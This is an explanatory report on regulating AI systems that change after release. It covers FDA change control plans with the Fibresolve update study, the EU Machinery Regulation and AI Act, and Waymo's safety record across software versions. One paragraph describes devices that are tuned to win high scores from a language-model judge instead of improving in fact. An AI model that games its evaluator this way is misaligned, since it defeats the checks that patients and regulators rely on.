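Caption Health's software uses ultrasound images to estimate how well a heart is pumping. The FDA received the application for the first version in March 2020 and cleared it in July. In March 2021 Caption applied to market another version, which the FDA took more than ten months to clear, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K210747*. The company applied a third time in September 2022. According to Innolitics, which publishes digests of FDA records, the purpose was to add a change control plan to the software the FDA had already cleared.

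A manufacturer normally needs a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a modest burden if the device changes every few years, but a company that could improve its model with each new batch of data has a reason to hold improvements back and submit them together. Meanwhile, a device with a known weakness may stay in use. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns of regulatory bottlenecks if companies lack well-designed plans.

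According to *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025), ethicists use the term "update problem" for the regulator's choice between a fixed version of a device and one that adapts. The FDA proposed change control plans in 2019 to address this, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

Under the statute, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, the FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A company therefore can't get an unsafe or ineffective device approved by promising to improve it. If a company seeks to market a device as substantially equivalent to an existing one, it must compare the device with the existing one as the FDA authorised it, before any changes under its plan. Otherwise, a competitor could base its application on a version that the FDA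 had never examined. The European Union's AI Act also has an exception for changes defined in advance, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA explains what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued this guidance in August 2025, and the FDA's summary of the current issue (2025) lists the same three parts. One of the guidance's invented examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. Its plan would contain:

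1. **A description of modifications.** This lists a limited number of specific changes. Here, the manufacturer would reduce the false-alarm rate while keeping the share of real emergencies detected within a stated margin of the original.
2. **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass marks, and explains how engineers will keep the test data away from the people training the model.
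3. **An impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, including their effects on the device's hardware and other software.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. Suppose the alarm originally detects 90 per cent of emergencies, and an update may lose up to 2 percentage points. If engineers compared each update only with the one before, five updates could lower the detection rate to 80 per cent without any of them failing the test. Comparing each update with the original as well would keep the rate at 88 per cent or above.

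If an update misses its pass marks and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the plan should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and withholding the update. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer can return devices to an earlier version if a problem appears after release.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Selling a device with changes that depart from its plan can break federal law, and the FDA can respond by seizing products or going to court.

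### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA says it will consider plans for software to install the changes automatically, which it also calls continuous learning. It notes that these plans are more complex, suggests limiting what the software may change, and advises manufacturers to discuss the plans with the agency early. Manufacturers must also specify in the plan how often updates will happen, which can range from once a year or less to continuously as the device encounters new data.

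This could allow online learning, but the protocol still has to show that each modification meets its acceptance criteria. A device that changed after every patient would therefore need either an automatic test before each update is released or proven limits on its parameters. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning.

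A plan may also allow different versions at different hospitals. The manufacturer has to say which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling should describe the version each user has. In the FDA's example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the company retrains it to work better for patients with a particular condition at particular sites.

The FDA's invented cases also show where a plan stops:

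| Device | Within its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software | More phones with adequate cameras | A thermal camera, or use by patients themselves |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
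| Feeding-tube software for chest X-rays | Better detection, more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

In the alarm example, the manufacturer retrained the model to detect more emergencies and found that the model could now predict them too. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the company can't advertise the new ability without a new application. In the stricter ventilator example, the company made the change it had planned but had to use a different standard for determining the correct answers, and that alone put the update outside the plan.

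### How many devices have one

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 per cent) had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The total of authorised AI devices had passed 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list on 5 September 2026, though the agency cautions that the list is incomplete.

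There appears to be no published count of devices that learn in service. A device with a pre-approved change plan doesn't necessarily learn in service, because the plan can also cover a single replacement of one frozen model with another.

Published results from using a plan are also scarce. One of the few detailed accounts is a study of Fibresolve, co-written by staff at Imvaria, the company that makes it.

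### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and has no known cause. Doctors find it hard to tell IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, and some patients need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the output as information for doctors to use alongside the rest of the assessment.

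Version 1 used only the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the planned change. Imvaria added a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The two networks produce a joint answer. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses version 1.

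According to the study, the FDA authorised the plan with the original device, which Innolitics dates to January 2024. But the FDA's database lists a separate clearance, for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", on 7 November 2025, and the FDA wrote in its clearance letter that its review included the plan. The study also refers to "the two versions specified" under the plan, which suggests that Imvaria wrote it with one particular upgrade in mind.

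Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients from two US centres, 83 with IPF and 217 with other lung diseases. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with IPF whom the software identifies, and *specificity* is the share of patients without IPF whom it correctly rules out. Version 2 needed sensitivity above 30 per cent and specificity above 80 per cent. The results also had to show, with statistical confidence, that neither figure was more than 10 percentage points below version 1's.

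| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| 137 with detailed scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| 137 with detailed scans | Specificity | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) |

The 30 per cent threshold is stricter than it looks, because the software has to beat it by more than chance would explain. With 83 patients, that takes at least 33 correct detections, only one fewer than version 1 made. The 10-point margin alone might have let through an update that made four fewer than version 1. Innolitics' *Fibresolve* states the original device's sensitivity target differently, as performing no worse than a panel of experts.

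Version 2 passed, but the evidence that it is better is weak. The versions disagreed on only ten of the 300 patients. Version 2 was right on six more patients overall, so it must have been right on eight of the ten and version 1 on two. Ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 11 per cent of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was modest and not statistically significant.

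If version 2 had failed, a plan that followed the FDA's guidance would have kept version 1 in service while Imvaria looked for the cause.

### Using the same test again

The 300 patients had already served as the test set for version 1's authorisation. Reusing them helps the comparison, because differences between the versions' results can't come from differences between two groups of patients. But the more often a company uses a test set, the weaker the evidence a good result provides, even if no one trains a model on that set.

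Suppose a company tries a worthless change that alters the answers for ten patients at random. The chance that the new answers are right for at least eight of them is about 5.5 per cent. If the company tries 20 such changes and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks this good is

1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68 per cent.

The company could then release that version in good faith, although it is no better than the old one. The same thing can happen slowly over several years of updates, as engineers see which patients the last version got wrong and choose changes that happen to suit those patients. Letting a manufacturer repeat a failed test gives it another chance to pass by luck, unless it really has found an unrelated cause for the failure.

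There is no sign that Imvaria selected its upgrade in this way. The study describes one change, specified in advance, and none of the test patients were in the training data. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues concede that their study is not an independent validation on new patients. They argue, however, that a direct comparison on a fixed set of well-established cases is far more efficient than a new clinical study for each update. Such cases are hard to collect. Surgical tissue was available for 94.7 per cent of the patients, and the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days.

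The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this bias, but it doesn't limit the number of uses. One remedy is a stricter pass mark. To keep the overall risk of a false success at 5 per cent across 20 attempts, a company could allow each attempt a risk of only 0.25 per cent. In the example, a change would then have to be right about all ten patients to pass, and many real improvements would fail. An outside body could also hold the data and report only a pass or a fail, so that engineers learn less from each test. Testing each change on new patients is the best remedy but also the most expensive.

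Testing on new patients would also solve the problem of outdated test data. Fibresolve's test cases come from a collection that hospitals and researchers assembled between 2005 and 2018. Comparing two versions on these scans can show which does better on them, but not whether both have become worse on the scanners and patients of 2026. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will add to or replace old data so that results reflect current patients and care.

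If a company uses a language model as a judge to score a device's answers, and keeps the updates that score best, it may end up with a device that is good at getting high scores from that judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard for validating such judges. An FDA discussion paper of 2026 suggests retesting modified devices against benchmarks, but doesn't specify what evidence is needed for a change selected by a judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change, but says the feasibility of its proposals is untested.

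### After the update

Monitoring could make up for some of the test set's weaknesses. The law lets the FDA require a manufacturer to give notice if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. Under the guidance, manufacturers should track safety and performance, and propose how to do so. They should say whether they have a plan to monitor performance in real use and, if not, why none is necessary.

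*Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises the guidance for not specifying how to measure safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes that regulators require continuing evidence on three quantities: how closely a device's stated probabilities still match what happens, how bad its worst results could be, and how much more harm its decisions have caused in total than better decisions would have. Devices close to the limits would get more frequent reviews. This would give regulators something definite to check, but someone would still have to collect reliable data on outcomes.

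That would be slow for Fibresolve, because a hospital may wait months for a final diagnosis. If doctors trust a positive result enough to skip the biopsy, there will be no tissue to check it against. A single hospital, like a single ship, would also see too few cases to notice a decline quickly, so several hospitals would have to pool their results. With 40 IPF patients a year, a fall in sensitivity from 45 to 35 per cent means only four fewer detections, and chance alone often moves the yearly total by three or more.

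Pooling, in turn, can hide a hospital where the software works badly. The test patients came from two centres, and 85.7 per cent of them were White. Their scans came from 23 scanner models by four manufacturers. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues found broadly consistent results across manufacturers but caution that the subgroups were small. Results differed much more clearly by stage of disease. Among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75 per cent of the expected value, both versions found only 11.8 per cent of IPF cases. A hospital that sees most of its patients early in the disease could therefore get much worse results than the overall 44.6 per cent, even with no drift or fault in the software.

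The FDA has a partial answer for the type of device that Caption makes. Its June 2026 order in the Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), requires enough test cases from important groups of patients and types of equipment to estimate performance for each. The labelling must describe situations in which the device may fail, give its current performance and include a version history. The FDA also recognises that misunderstanding a change may lead users to treat a patient wrongly. A hospital can use this information to judge whether its patients resemble those in the test, but only if someone there reads it after each update.

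Adapting the model to each hospital would address the differences more directly, but each local version would need its own evidence. A small group of patients provides little, as Fibresolve's results show. Twenty-nine of the test patients had no measurement of lung capacity, so version 1 assessed them. Eight of them had IPF, and the software found five, a sensitivity of 62.5 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 31 to 86 per cent. A hospital with eight confirmed cases could not tell from a result like this whether its local version was better than the one it replaced.

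## European law on machines with self-evolving behaviour

From 20 January 2027, new machines sold in the European Union must meet its *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers factory robots, presses and saws, but not aircraft, cars or seagoing ships, which have their own rules. A 2024 amendment added emergency procedures, and another in July 2026 changed how the regulation relates to the AI Act. Neither changed the starting date. In 2026, legislators also considered the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which concerns digital documents and technical specifications.

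Suppose a company makes a robot arm that packs boxes beside workers. Cameras monitor the floor, and a neural network stops the arm when a person comes too close. The company built the network into the arm and doesn't sell it separately.

### When an outside body must take part

For most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own product, declares that it conforms and attaches the CE mark. For some categories, the law also requires a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such work. The Machinery Regulation puts two kinds of learned system in its strictest category:

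- Safety components sold on their own "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".
- Machines with such a system built in, if nobody has sold that system separately. The notified body then assesses only the learned system.

A safety function reduces a risk, for example by stopping a robot arm. A network that only planned the quickest way to pack a box would not need outside assessment on this ground, even if it learned continuously.

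The manufacturer of a system in the strictest category can choose between three routes:

1. **Type-examination.** The notified body examines the design and a specimen, and issues a certificate for up to five years. The manufacturer then makes sure that every machine matches the approved type.
2. **Full quality assurance.** The notified body approves the manufacturer's procedures for design, production and testing, and keeps them under surveillance.
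3. **Unit verification.** The notified body examines each machine individually.

A less strict category includes ordinary protective devices for detecting people. Their manufacturers need a notified body unless they follow *harmonised standards* that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that the law accepts as evidence of conformity.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) adds that a machine does not need outside certification merely because it contains a learned component that a notified body has already assessed. This avoids repeated work, but the component's approval may not cover the rest of the machine. Suppose a worker walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m per second. If the arm's neural network takes 0.2 seconds to detect him and the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, he covers 1.12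 m, so a stopping line 1.2 m from the arm is just enough. If the owner fits a heavier gripper and the arm takes 0.8 seconds to stop, he covers 1.6 m and the arm can hit him, even though the network has not changed. The preamble leaves such interactions between components to the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

### Limits on what a machine may learn

Under the Machinery Regulation, a self-evolving machine designed to work with some autonomy must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". For the arm, that might mean packing boxes from one conveyor and staying within 1.5 m of its base. Mechanical stops could keep it within that distance whatever the software learned, just as the separate trip keeps the tank from overflowing.

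That rule doesn't protect a worker standing within the 1.5 m, but another does. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment, and the control system must prevent the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". The regulation therefore permits learning in service, but only within limits. If the arm's software could adjust its own stopping line, for example, the manufacturer might let it move the line outwards from 1.2 m but never inwards. It is much harder to set such a limit on the thousands of weights that determine what the network recognises as a person.

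The risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in ways the manufacturer intends and can foresee at the time of sale. After the sale, it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.

The regulation requires several records:

| Record | Machines | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All | Five years from the upload |
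| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | Self-evolving | One year from collection |
| Technical documentation, including the safety software's source code or logic if authorities need it | All | Ten years from sale |

For a machine that relies on sensor data for safety, the documentation should also describe the system's limitations, its data, and how the manufacturer developed and tested it.

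The first two records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority asks for them. Unlike ETSI's auditing scheme, the regulation doesn't require anyone to check them regularly for drift, so an authority might open them only after an accident.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". If the term covers only models that learn in service, a company could freeze a robot arm's network and assess it without a notified body. If it covers every trained model, the company would still need a notified body after freezing the network.

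Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, interprets "self-evolving behaviour" broadly. It argues that lawmakers were worried about unpredictable and complex behaviour, which training produces whether or not the model keeps learning after sale. It therefore treats training as a form of evolution whose results appear in operation. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* adds that a model with fixed parameters may count as self-evolving if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek would gain business from this interpretation, since most machine-learning components would then face the stricter rules.

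The preamble gives this some support. It explains that self-evolving systems need outside assessment because of their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. A frozen network also depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that is still learning.

But the preamble also exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition, since it can't learn in service, but it doesn't clearly meet the second, because no programmer wrote the rules it uses to recognise people.

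The regulation's wording supports the narrow view. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term would be redundant alongside "using machine learning approaches". Responding to new inputs is also a poor test of evolution, because even a relief valve responds to changes in pressure. The regulation also refers to a "learning phase" and an "intended evolution", which describe a machine that changes after its manufacturer has finished it.

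Guidance on "adaptiveness", a related term in the AI Act, supports the same conclusion. The European Commission interprets the term in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). According to Matheson's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on Definition of an AI System*, it means a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change while in use. A frozen model has no such capacity. However, the guidelines are not binding, and they interpret a different word in a different law.

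CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, tells its members in *The new Machinery Regulation is published* that systems with self-evolving behaviour will need validation by a notified body, but it repeats the regulation's phrase without explaining which systems it covers. A manufacturer with a frozen model still has to decide whether the phrase includes that model. The narrow reading, which excludes frozen models, is more natural, but a company that relies on it risks disagreement from an authority or a court.

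### Planned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own rules for systems that change. Its main duties apply to *high-risk* systems. An AI safety component is high-risk if certain European product laws, including the one on machinery, require an outside body to assess the product it belongs to.

The AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the purpose for which the system was assessed can also count. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

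Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This rule resembles the US plan for changes to medical devices.

A statement that "the network will improve with experience" would hardly meet this condition, because it doesn't specify any particular change. The documentation must explain the technical means of keeping the system compliant. For the arm, the company might state which weights can change and by how much, and promise that every version will miss an approaching person fewer than once in 10,000 approaches. If learning took the network past those limits, the company could no longer call the change pre-determined. The Act does not specify how much detail is enough, but it requires the Commission to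 publish guidelines on substantial modification.

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also deal with any loops that remain. The arm could easily have such a loop. Suppose the network often misses workers in dark overalls, and the software labels each new image according to what the network detected. The missed workers go into the training data as empty floor, so the next version becomes more confident that dark shapes are not people. BCOOLER's choices limited its later data in a similar way. A separate sensor, such as a pressure mat, could supply labels that don't depend on the network's detections.

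### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Those the Act lists by use, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
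| Those in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission wanted to tie the rules' start date to the availability of standards and guidance, but legislators chose fixed dates, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

Under the Digital Omnibus, a company that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This spares companies from redesigning existing products, but it also gives them a reason to delay updates that would make those products safer.

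The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of the AI Act for products governed mainly by their own laws. Most of the Act, including Articles 15 and 43, therefore does not apply directly to machines. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, says in its article *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

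Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including the duty to control feedback loops, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They don't have to reflect Article 43, so its exception for pre-determined changes won't automatically carry over.

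The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of substantial modification, which also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. But it is narrower because the change must both create a hazard or increase a risk and make certain protective measures necessary. These are either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to ensure the machine's stability or strength. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, unless they are a consumer changing their own machine.

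### The robot arm in three versions

The company could freeze the arm's network, retrain it every month or let it learn during operation. Under the law as it stands for January 2027, the duties would be roughly these:

| Network | What needs assessment | By whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Frozen | The trained network and its place in the arm | The company, and a notified body if "self-evolving" includes frozen models | Before sale, and at least every five years if there is a type certificate |
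| (b) Retrained monthly | The first version, then either each new version or the procedure that produces them | The company, and a notified body if the system counts as self-evolving | Before sale, then at each release or through regular surveillance |
| (c) Updated during operation | The starting network, the learning method and its limits | The company and a notified body | Before sale, and again if the company changes the method or its limits |

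If the network is frozen, the company can probably assess the arm without a notified body on the narrow reading. The strictest category expressly includes learned systems built into machines, but the less strict entry for devices that detect people has no similar wording for built-in devices. If the company sold the frozen detector separately, that entry would apply, and the company could avoid a notified body only by following suitable harmonised standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May that until such standards are published, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of the art.

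The meaning of "self-evolving" may also determine whether the arm's network is high-risk under the AI Act. If no law requires outside assessment of the network, it is not high-risk on that ground, and the requirements due in 2028 won't apply to it. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on high-risk classification. These could help once they are final.

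A certificate for a frozen network can also stay valid after the conditions in which the manufacturer tested it have changed. When a type certificate comes up for renewal, the manufacturer can confirm that neither the design nor the state of the art has changed. If the notified body agrees, it renews the certificate without new tests. But the factories using the arm may have changed their lighting or their workers' overalls since the original tests. The manufacturer must act if it has reason to believe that the arm no longer conforms, but the renewal procedure does not itself require it to check.

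It is debatable whether a network that the company's engineers retrain every month is self-evolving, because the engineers change it and the arm does not. A cautious company would involve a notified body anyway. Under type-examination, it would have to report every modification that might affect conformity and obtain additional approval. New weights in a network that detects people could always affect conformity, so monthly retraining might require about 60 additions to a five-year certificate.

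Full quality assurance looks more practical, because the notified body can approve the procedure for collecting data, retraining and testing. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence takes 30,000 approaches without a miss. The company could replay recorded approaches every month, but reusing them would gradually weaken the evidence, as with the medical test set. The law does not specify whether a notified body could accept 60 versions in advance based on its approval of the procedure.

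The approval rule also leaves a gap for arms already in factories. It concerns the certified type, to which new machines must conform. A planned update to an existing arm is not a substantial modification, so it does not trigger a new assessment on that ground. Under a literal reading, the company might need approval to sell new arms with version 14 but not to send version 14 to customers who bought the arm last year. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, because a faulty version is just as dangerous on an old arm.

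The position is different if a factory owner retrains the network on its own images and the manufacturer never planned for this. If the new version misses more people, the owner has increased a risk, but might remove it by restoring the old weights, without adding a guard or any other device. It is then unclear whether the retraining was a substantial modification, and so whether the owner has legally become the manufacturer.

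**Learning during operation.** This network is self-evolving under any interpretation of the term, so a notified body must take part. Type-examination suits it badly because the specimen in the laboratory shows only how the network behaves before it has learned anything in a factory. The company would need evidence that no permitted update could create a hazard. Limits on the weights alone would not provide that evidence, as the NF-15B showed.

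The record-keeping rules also fit this case poorly. The five-year log covers versions "uploaded" after sale, and an arm that changes its own weights may never upload one. The one-year record covers data on the network's decisions, but investigators might not be able to reproduce a decision without the weights that made it. If the network has 10 million 4-byte weights and updates them once a second, saving every version takes about 1.15 terabytes per eight-hour shift. The company could instead save the starting weights and all the data the network learned from, then repeat the learning after an accident, but this works only if the software gives exactly the same result each time.

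It is unclear who is responsible if the arm learns something the company did not foresee. The rule on substantial modification applies to a "natural or legal person" who makes such a modification, but here the machine has changed itself. The company would still have to correct an arm that no longer met the legal requirements, though it might argue that the factory's unusual data caused the problem.

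The company could avoid many of these difficulties by adding an independent protection layer, such as a conventional laser scanner that stops the arm whenever anything crosses the 1.2 m line. The network could then learn to slow the arm earlier and more smoothly. The network would no longer ensure the safety function, so the rule requiring a notified body for self-evolving safety systems should not apply to it. But the scanner cannot distinguish workers from trolleys, so the arm would also stop for trolleys, which the network was supposed to prevent by recognising people.

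## Waymo's software updates and the roads around its cars

A packing robot can stop whenever anything crosses a line on the floor, but stopping is often unsafe for a driverless taxi, because a car standing in a junction or a freeway lane is a hazard. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 4,488 driverless taxis in November 2026 and was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

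According to its safety page, Waymo judges each "software release candidate" against approval guidelines called its Safety Framework. Its assurance case, which it calls a safety case, includes an independent analysis of whether that process is suitable. After release, crash data from the road serve as a further check.

Waymo then sends fixes to the cars as over-the-air updates. This is consistent with frozen models, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a car changes its own parameters while driving. It is unclear from them what pass marks a candidate must meet, or how much of an update is retraining and how much is rewritten code. Updates also reach the fleet gradually. One update in 2026 took from mid-September to 6 November to reach every car, so for about seven weeks some cars ran the old software while others ran the new.

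### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
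| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

On these figures, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more injury crashes.

To build the benchmark, researchers start with police-reported crashes and the miles people drive in the same counties. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. Finally, they raise the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent. The figures for airbags and serious injuries include no such correction, which probably favours the human drivers.

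The average for human drivers includes drunk and drowsy drivers and people in old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than an alert person in a new car. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is now, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers drive. It also says it has compared its collision avoidance with a model of an attentive driver, and its insurance claims with those of people driving the latest cars.

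According to Quartz (2026), analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The statistics also count only crashes. The Verge Today (2026) notes that blocked junctions and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in the federal data, and cites a report that a Waymo car held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo says that its crash comparison does not establish whether the cars are safe enough, and it relies on its safety case for that judgement.

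The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It excluded duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer reportable crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the data covered few miles, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers.

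The two analyses almost agree on injuries, so Waymo's cars have almost certainly hurt fewer people on city streets than human drivers would have. But IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

### One average for many versions

The 271 million miles cover years of software versions. Waymo breaks down the miles by place in its downloadable data, but does not mention a breakdown by software version in its description of the files. The average could therefore obscure a bad version. If the newest version drove 10 million of those miles and injured people as often as human drivers do, the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 79 per cent.

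Each software version builds up its own safety record quickly for common crashes but slowly for serious ones. In an earlier safety update, Waymo said its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a version used for six weeks covers 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 16, so it would soon be clear if a version were no safer than people. Human drivers would have about five serious-injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars most likely none. An update that doubled Waymo's usual risk of serious injury would probably still finish its six weeks without such a crash.

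Deaths are rarer still. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average American driver. That is slightly more than Waymo's fleet had driven by June 2026 on all its software versions. Unless some evidence carries over from one version to the next, each version will be replaced before anyone can say much about the deaths it might cause.

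### When a clean record carries over

Bishop and his co-authors start with the more modest question of how much longer a fleet can run before the chance of a mishap becomes too high. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident that the software in a self-driving factory crane has no dangerous fault, and the crane then works for a year without a mishap. If there is no such fault, the crane will never have a mishap. A fault that causes frequent mishaps would probably have caused one by now, and a fault that causes one every thousand years is unlikely to do so soon. The worst case is a fault that causes mishaps at some rate between these, and even then there is a 94 per cent chance that the next five years will pass without one.

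This assumes that the number of cranes stays the same. If the factory adds cranes at a steady rate, the fleet does the same amount of work in about a year and a half instead of five years.

City traffic is too complicated for anyone to be 90 per cent sure that a robotaxi has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues suggest starting instead from a belief that its failure rate is below some small figure, an approach that works for early, small-scale operation. Software updates are also a problem because the calculation assumes a constant chance of failure. Miles driven on old versions can count for the new one if the company has convincing evidence that its changes have not reduced safety. Any error from counting them would then understate the new version's safety.

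A company usually can't be certain that a new software version is at least as safe as the old one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, derive a formula for when it is only partly confident. Suppose a company wants to show that a new version causes a serious crash on fewer than one trip in a million, and the old version has a very long record without one. The engineers are 95 per cent confident that the new version is no worse than the old, however safe the old one really is. They might base this figure on similar past updates, about one in 20 of which reduced safety.

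In the worst case that fits these beliefs, there is a 95 per cent chance that the new version almost never crashes and a 5 per cent chance that it only just misses the target. If it misses the target, the chance of n trips without a serious crash is e^(−n/1,000,000). After n clean trips, the company's confidence that it has met the target is therefore about

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−n/1,000,000)).

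The table compares this with a company that has no old record. Its engineers are 80 per cent confident, from development and simulation alone, that the new version easily meets the target.

| Clean trips by the new version | Confidence with the old record | Confidence without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| 500,000 | 96.9% | 86.8% |
| 1.65 million | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| 3.2 million | 99.8% | 99.0% |

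At half a million trips a week, the old version's record cuts the time needed for 99 per cent confidence from more than six weeks to just over three. But no number of clean trips by the old version can raise the starting confidence above 95 per cent, because the remaining doubt is about the update.

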